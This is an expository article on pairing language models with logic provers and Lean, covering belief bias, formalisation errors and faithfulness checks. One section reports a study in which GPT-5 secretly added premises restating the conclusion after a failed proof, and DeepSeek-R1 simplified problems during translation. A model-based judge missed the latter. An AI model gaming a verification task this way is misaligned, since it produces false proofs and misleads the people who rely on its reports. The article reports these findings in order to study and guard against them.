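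People also disagree about what some sentences mean. One argument in the SemEval data has the premises "It is not true that any flower is a plant" and "All things that are roses are flowers", and the conclusion that some roses are not plants. The organisers took the first premise to mean that no flower is a plant, which makes the argument valid if there are any roses. Kartáč and colleagues' system interpreted it as "not every flower is a plant", so all roses could still be plants. When they tested the system on 500 of the training arguments, 21 of its answers were marked wrong. The researchers attributed ten of these to incorrect labels, nine to ambiguities of this kind and only two to clear errors by the system.

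Some answers that count as belief bias may also be correct. Gemini 3 Flash accepted an argument that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. Muhamad and colleagues attribute this to the conclusion's plausibility. But the competition assumed that every term has members, and if there are bikes and they are all vehicles, some vehicles must be bikes. The argument isn't a proper syllogism, because it never uses the premise about cars, but a model trained on the organisers' labels would learn to reject an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises.

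## Should the inference be left to a separate prover?

A network trained on logic may score 100% on a test and still get the next argument wrong. A prover is a program that derives conclusions from formulas by fixed rules, so a true-sounding conclusion can't lead it to accept an invalid argument. But it can't process ordinary language, so researchers combine it with a language model. The model translates the argument into formulas, a step called formalisation, and the prover works out what follows from them.

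### Labradors in first-order logic

Take the argument "All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines." In first-order logic, ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is an x", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". With L, C and D for labradors, canines and dogs, the system works like this:

1. The model translates the premises as ∀x (L(x) → C(x)) and ∀x (L(x) → D(x)), and the conclusion as ∃x (D(x) ∧ C(x)).
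2. The prover assumes the premises and the opposite of the conclusion, ∀x ¬(D(x) ∧ C(x)), which means that nothing is both a dog and a canine.
3. It looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid.

The premises imply that any labrador is both a dog and a canine, and the prover has assumed that nothing is both, so it can derive that there are no labradors. Neither premise implies that labradors exist, so this isn't a contradiction and the conclusion doesn't follow. If the model adds a third premise, ∃x L(x) ("there are labradors"), the prover can derive a contradiction and the argument is valid.

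In traditional logic, the argument is valid on the assumption that every term has members. Bertolazzi and colleagues also label it valid, so a system that stopped at the first translation would be scored wrong. The prover was right both times about the formulas it received. People who talk about labradors normally assume that some exist, and the first translation left that assumption out.

Finding no proof is also weaker evidence than finding one. A program can always decide whether a syllogism is valid, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do so for every argument in first-order logic. On harder problems, a prover may run out of time.

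### The first systems

Two systems from 2023 established the approach. In Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, the model translates each problem for one of four solvers, depending on the type of problem. If the solver can't run the formulas, the system can return the error message to the model for another attempt. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-4, without that repair step:

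| Test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | With solver | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77 | 99 | 83 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 53 | 68 | 80 | 99 |
| FOLIO | 69 | 71 | 79 | 80 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71 | 75 | 88 | 100 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 33 | 35 | 43 | 33 |

Only a third of the translations of the law school puzzles ran, and the system fell back on GPT-4's chain of thought for the rest. On PrOntoQA every translation ran, yet the solver did worse than the chain of thought, so some of the translations must have been grammatical but wrong. Error messages don't help with such mistakes. On FOLIO they raised the share of translations that ran from 80% to 86%, but the translations that ran were no more accurate.

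*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used a single prover, Prover9. The model translated each problem ten times, and the most common result became the answer. With GPT-4, the system got 98% of the ProofWriter problems right, 26 percentage points more than chain of thought. Its accuracy barely fell as the proofs became longer, whereas GPT-4 alone did worse with each extra step. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural language, the two methods did not differ significantly.

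The researchers also had the models write the formulas and then do the inference themselves. This brought little or no benefit, so the improvement came from the prover.

The two methods made different mistakes. In one FOLIO problem, students with an F1 visa have to apply for permission to work, and Mike has to apply. GPT-4's chain of thought concluded from this that Mike has an F1 visa. That is the common human mistake of reading "all A are B" as "all B are A", and a prover can't make it.

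The prover's failures mostly came from missing information. Given that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*, it could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person. The system therefore answered "uncertain" more often. When it answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60% of the problems that had a definite answer, compared with 75% for chain of thought.

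### What a prover adds in 2026

The approach helps most when the model reasons poorly but translates well. For the SemEval competition on belief bias, Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters. It wrote each statement as a formula in LaTeX, the notation scientists use to typeset mathematics, and a simple program converted the result for Prover9. The program also added the statements that each term has members, as the labradors argument requires. They tested several versions on 500 arguments:

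| | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model writes formulas and judges them | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Model writes in Prover9's notation, Prover9 judges | 86.0% | 12.2 |
| Model writes in LaTeX, Prover9 judges | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The text models are trained on contains much more LaTeX than Prover9 notation. When the model wrote directly for Prover9, 18% of its formulas had syntax errors.

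The last row's content effect of 2.3 is about what chance would produce in an unbiased system with that accuracy. The other rows are harder to interpret, because the competition's measure also counts a general tendency to reject arguments. If half the arguments are valid and a model's only mistake is to reject some of the valid ones regardless of subject, its content effect equals its error rate. The error rates in the first three rows are 15.8%, 20.8% and 14.0%, all close to the content effects. The prover clearly made the system more accurate, but these figures don't show how much belief bias it removed.

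The prover also helped when some premises were irrelevant. The system removed one premise at a time and counted it as needed if the proof no longer worked. This method scored 88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen premises, compared with 73 when the model picked the premises from the formulas.

Muhamad and colleagues used a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and didn't need a general prover. Gemini rewrote each argument in a standard form such as "All A are B. All C are A. All C are B." A short program then identified the form and looked it up in a list of the 24 valid ones, which includes the form of the labradors argument. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 98.4% to 100% in English, and from 96.9% to 100% across 12 languages if Gemini first translated the arguments into English.

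Without that step, the program rejected a valid French argument about dogs, poodles and canines, because the text used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", which left two terms instead of three. When the test combined several languages with irrelevant premises, the full system scored 90.6%, compared with 87.0% for Gemini alone.

### Can belief return through the translation?

A prover keeps beliefs out of the inference, but a language model still translates the argument, and its knowledge of the world could affect the translation. The model could turn an implausible premise into a plausible one or add a premise that the argument lacks, and the prover could not detect the change.

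An example that Muhamad and colleagues use to explain their method shows the danger. The original argument is that some housecats enjoy chasing mice and any animal that enjoys this is a feline, so all cats are animals. The standard form is that all felines are animals and all cats are animals, so all cats are felines. It no longer mentions chasing mice, and both premises are now familiar facts. The change may be a mistake made in writing the paper rather than in Gemini's output. Both arguments are invalid, so a test that scored only the final answer would miss the change.

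Kartáč and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by having the model translate each statement separately, without seeing the ones it had yet to translate. But translating the whole argument at once worked just as well, with an accuracy of 95.8% and a content effect of 2.1. So on short syllogisms, seeing the conclusion doesn't seem to make the model change the premises. A more direct test would compare translation errors in plausible and implausible premises of the same form.

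Longer problems give a translator more chances to change the meaning. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate and prove 303 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the models did both at once, they mostly translated faithfully. When told to prove an answer that didn't follow, they usually reported failure, even if the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

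Splitting the work into translation and proof made things worse. GPT-5 was supposed to leave its translation unchanged while it looked for a proof, but it added new premises in 107 of 909 attempts. More than half of the added premises that the researchers classified restated the conclusion. This tended to happen after a proof had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered its finished translation, but it sometimes made the problem easier while translating.

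Both habits appear in one problem, whose premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and whose conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs an extra rule linking medals won in a city to the Games held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. GPT-5 translated it correctly, found no proof and added the conclusion as a premise, though its final answer was "uncertain". A program can detect GPT-5's change by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's change is harder to detect, and a language model acting as judge missed it.

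A translator can be right to supply a premise. Adding the fact that Harry is a person, for example, makes the argument work as its author intended. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, a 2025 study of translation into first-order logic, objects to a scoring method that counted it as an error when OpenAI's o3-mini added that the University of Edinburgh is a university. A system could list such additions separately, so that the user can see which premises came from the model.

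Another safeguard is to translate the formula back into ordinary language, formalise the result again and have a solver check whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tested this on legal rules. Rules that failed the check had drifted from their original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. The check can still miss a misreading that the model makes both times. Rewording the original could also help, since *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found that using a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning can affect whether the translation is correct.

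### What is hard to put into formulas

Real documents leave much more unstated than logic puzzles do. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, re-examined 400 examples from a collection of confidentiality agreements that earlier annotators had labelled for what each contract implies. In 89 cases where the annotators had found that a clause implied or contradicted a statement, the researchers decided that it did neither without an unstated assumption. For example, a clause may allow the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This doesn't strictly imply that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state why the information was disclosed.

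By the stricter standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time when it read the contracts directly, 75% when it wrote formulas for the solver Z3, and 83% when it judged the formulas itself. All five models in the study did better judging their own formulas than with Z3. The solver often returned "neutral" because the translation lacked a link between two clauses, and the models filled in such links from their own knowledge. They also filled in links when they should not have. Claude wrongly accepted an inference that needed an unstated assumption in 9% of examples when it judged the formulas, compared with 4% for Z3. A lawyer might prefer Z3 because it is more cautious, even though it is less accurate overall.

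Vague words cause a different problem. Suppose someone with a million dollars is rich, and anyone who is rich would still be rich with one dollar less. Both premises sound true, but a prover that applies the second a million times will validly conclude that someone with no money is rich. People would stop accepting the second premise somewhere along the way, but the meaning of "rich" doesn't determine where.

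General statements with exceptions can be worse. If a model translates "birds fly" as "every bird flies", and the text also mentions a penguin that can't fly, the premises contradict each other. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, because they can never all be true while the statement is false. The prover could then prove claims that have nothing to do with birds. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems with contradictory premises, and the models could prove both the conclusion and its opposite.

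Provers like Prover9 also can't represent degrees of belief. Premises that are each probable may be unlikely to all be true, like the 100 beliefs in Harman's argument, but the prover treats every premise as certain. Pan and colleagues suggest adding systems that attach weights or probabilities to rules, such as Markov logic networks. The translator would then also have to find suitable numbers, which most texts don't provide.

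### Proofs in Lean

In mathematics, terms have exact definitions and authors are expected to state their assumptions, so these problems are much smaller. Lean can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, and a proof earns it only if every step is valid. In the logic puzzles, the reward depended only on the final answer, so a model could earn it with bad reasoning.

Google DeepMind trained its system AlphaProof in this way. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous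 problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the proof and a later 76,000-line version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

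Lean's check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement from the stated assumptions, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, people can check this themselves because the statement is short. It is that if a function called ζ is zero at s, then s either is a negative even integer or has real part ½. Someone who checks this statement, the definitions behind it and the assumptions doesn't need to read the proof.

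Other statements are easier to get wrong. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A system built on GPT-5.2 produced code that Lean accepted for 87% of the statements, but only 58% passed two checks for faithfulness, both done by language models. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real mistranslations. Showing the system Lean's error messages led Lean to accept more translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the faithfulness checks.

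One mistranslated textbook statement was that if a set of square matrices contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each, it also contains the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's library gives their "inverse" as the zero matrix. The Lean version looks right but is false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions and doesn't contain the identity.

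Newer models make fewer such errors. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that GPT-5.2 accepted as faithful for 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own unaided translations. A review of the 54 translations GPT-5.2 had rejected found only four real errors. The true number may be higher, because Opus 5.5 did the first stage of the review, including for its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 had accepted.

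Checks by language models can also miss serious mistakes. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a translated theorem about the points where a function equals zero. The source lists these points in order of their distance from zero, but the translation lists them in order of their real parts, and no such list exists. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, so Lean accepted a proof of the theorem and would have accepted a proof of anything. Every language model that checked the translation judged it faithful. Mei and Douglas found the error by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and seeing that the proof still worked.

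They also test statements by plugging in numbers. One textbook statement implies that there is a constant C for which |z| ≤ C|z|² whenever |z| ≤ 1. This is false for any nonzero z with |z| < 1/C. The Lean translation faithfully reproduced the textbook's error. A translator that quietly corrected the statement would have produced a better theorem but hidden the error from the reader, just as a translator of everyday arguments might hide an implausible premise.

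On a test set that included deliberate errors, 5% of the translations that passed all of Mei and Douglas's checks were wrong, compared with 16% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted on its own. However, the checks flagged 45% of the correct translations, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5, so people or other models have more to review.

### Logic inside the network

Some designs combine logic and the network more closely. In LogicGuide (2024), Gabriel Poesia and co-workers used a prover to constrain a language model as it writes. At each formal step, the prover works out which continuations are valid, and the model has to choose one of them. The model can't write an invalid formal step, but it can still choose an unhelpful one or start from a bad translation.

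Another method adds a penalty during training when a network's outputs break a rule. Suppose the rule is that every dog is an animal, and a network gives a picture a 90% chance of showing a dog but only a 20% chance of showing an animal. If the two outputs are treated as independent, the chance that they break the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the penalty is −log(1 − 0.72), or about 1.27. Raising the chance of an animal to 95% reduces the penalty to about 0.05. The penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out.

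DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and co-workers introduced in 2018, puts the network inside a logic program that handles probabilities. In one task, the network learns to read handwritten digits from examples that give only the sum of two digits. Suppose the network gives the first digit an 80% probability of being a 3 and a 20% probability of being an 8, and gives the second a 100% probability of being a 5. The program then gives the sum 8 a probability of 80% and the sum 13 a probability of 20%. If the correct sum is 8, training raises the probability that the network assigns to the first digit being a 3. The network does not learn the rule for addition, which people have to write into the program.

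Pan and colleagues object that earlier designs combining networks and logic often need parts hand-built for a particular task, or are hard to train. A general-purpose language model can translate many kinds of problem after seeing a few examples, so they left the network unchanged and gave the inference to a separate solver.
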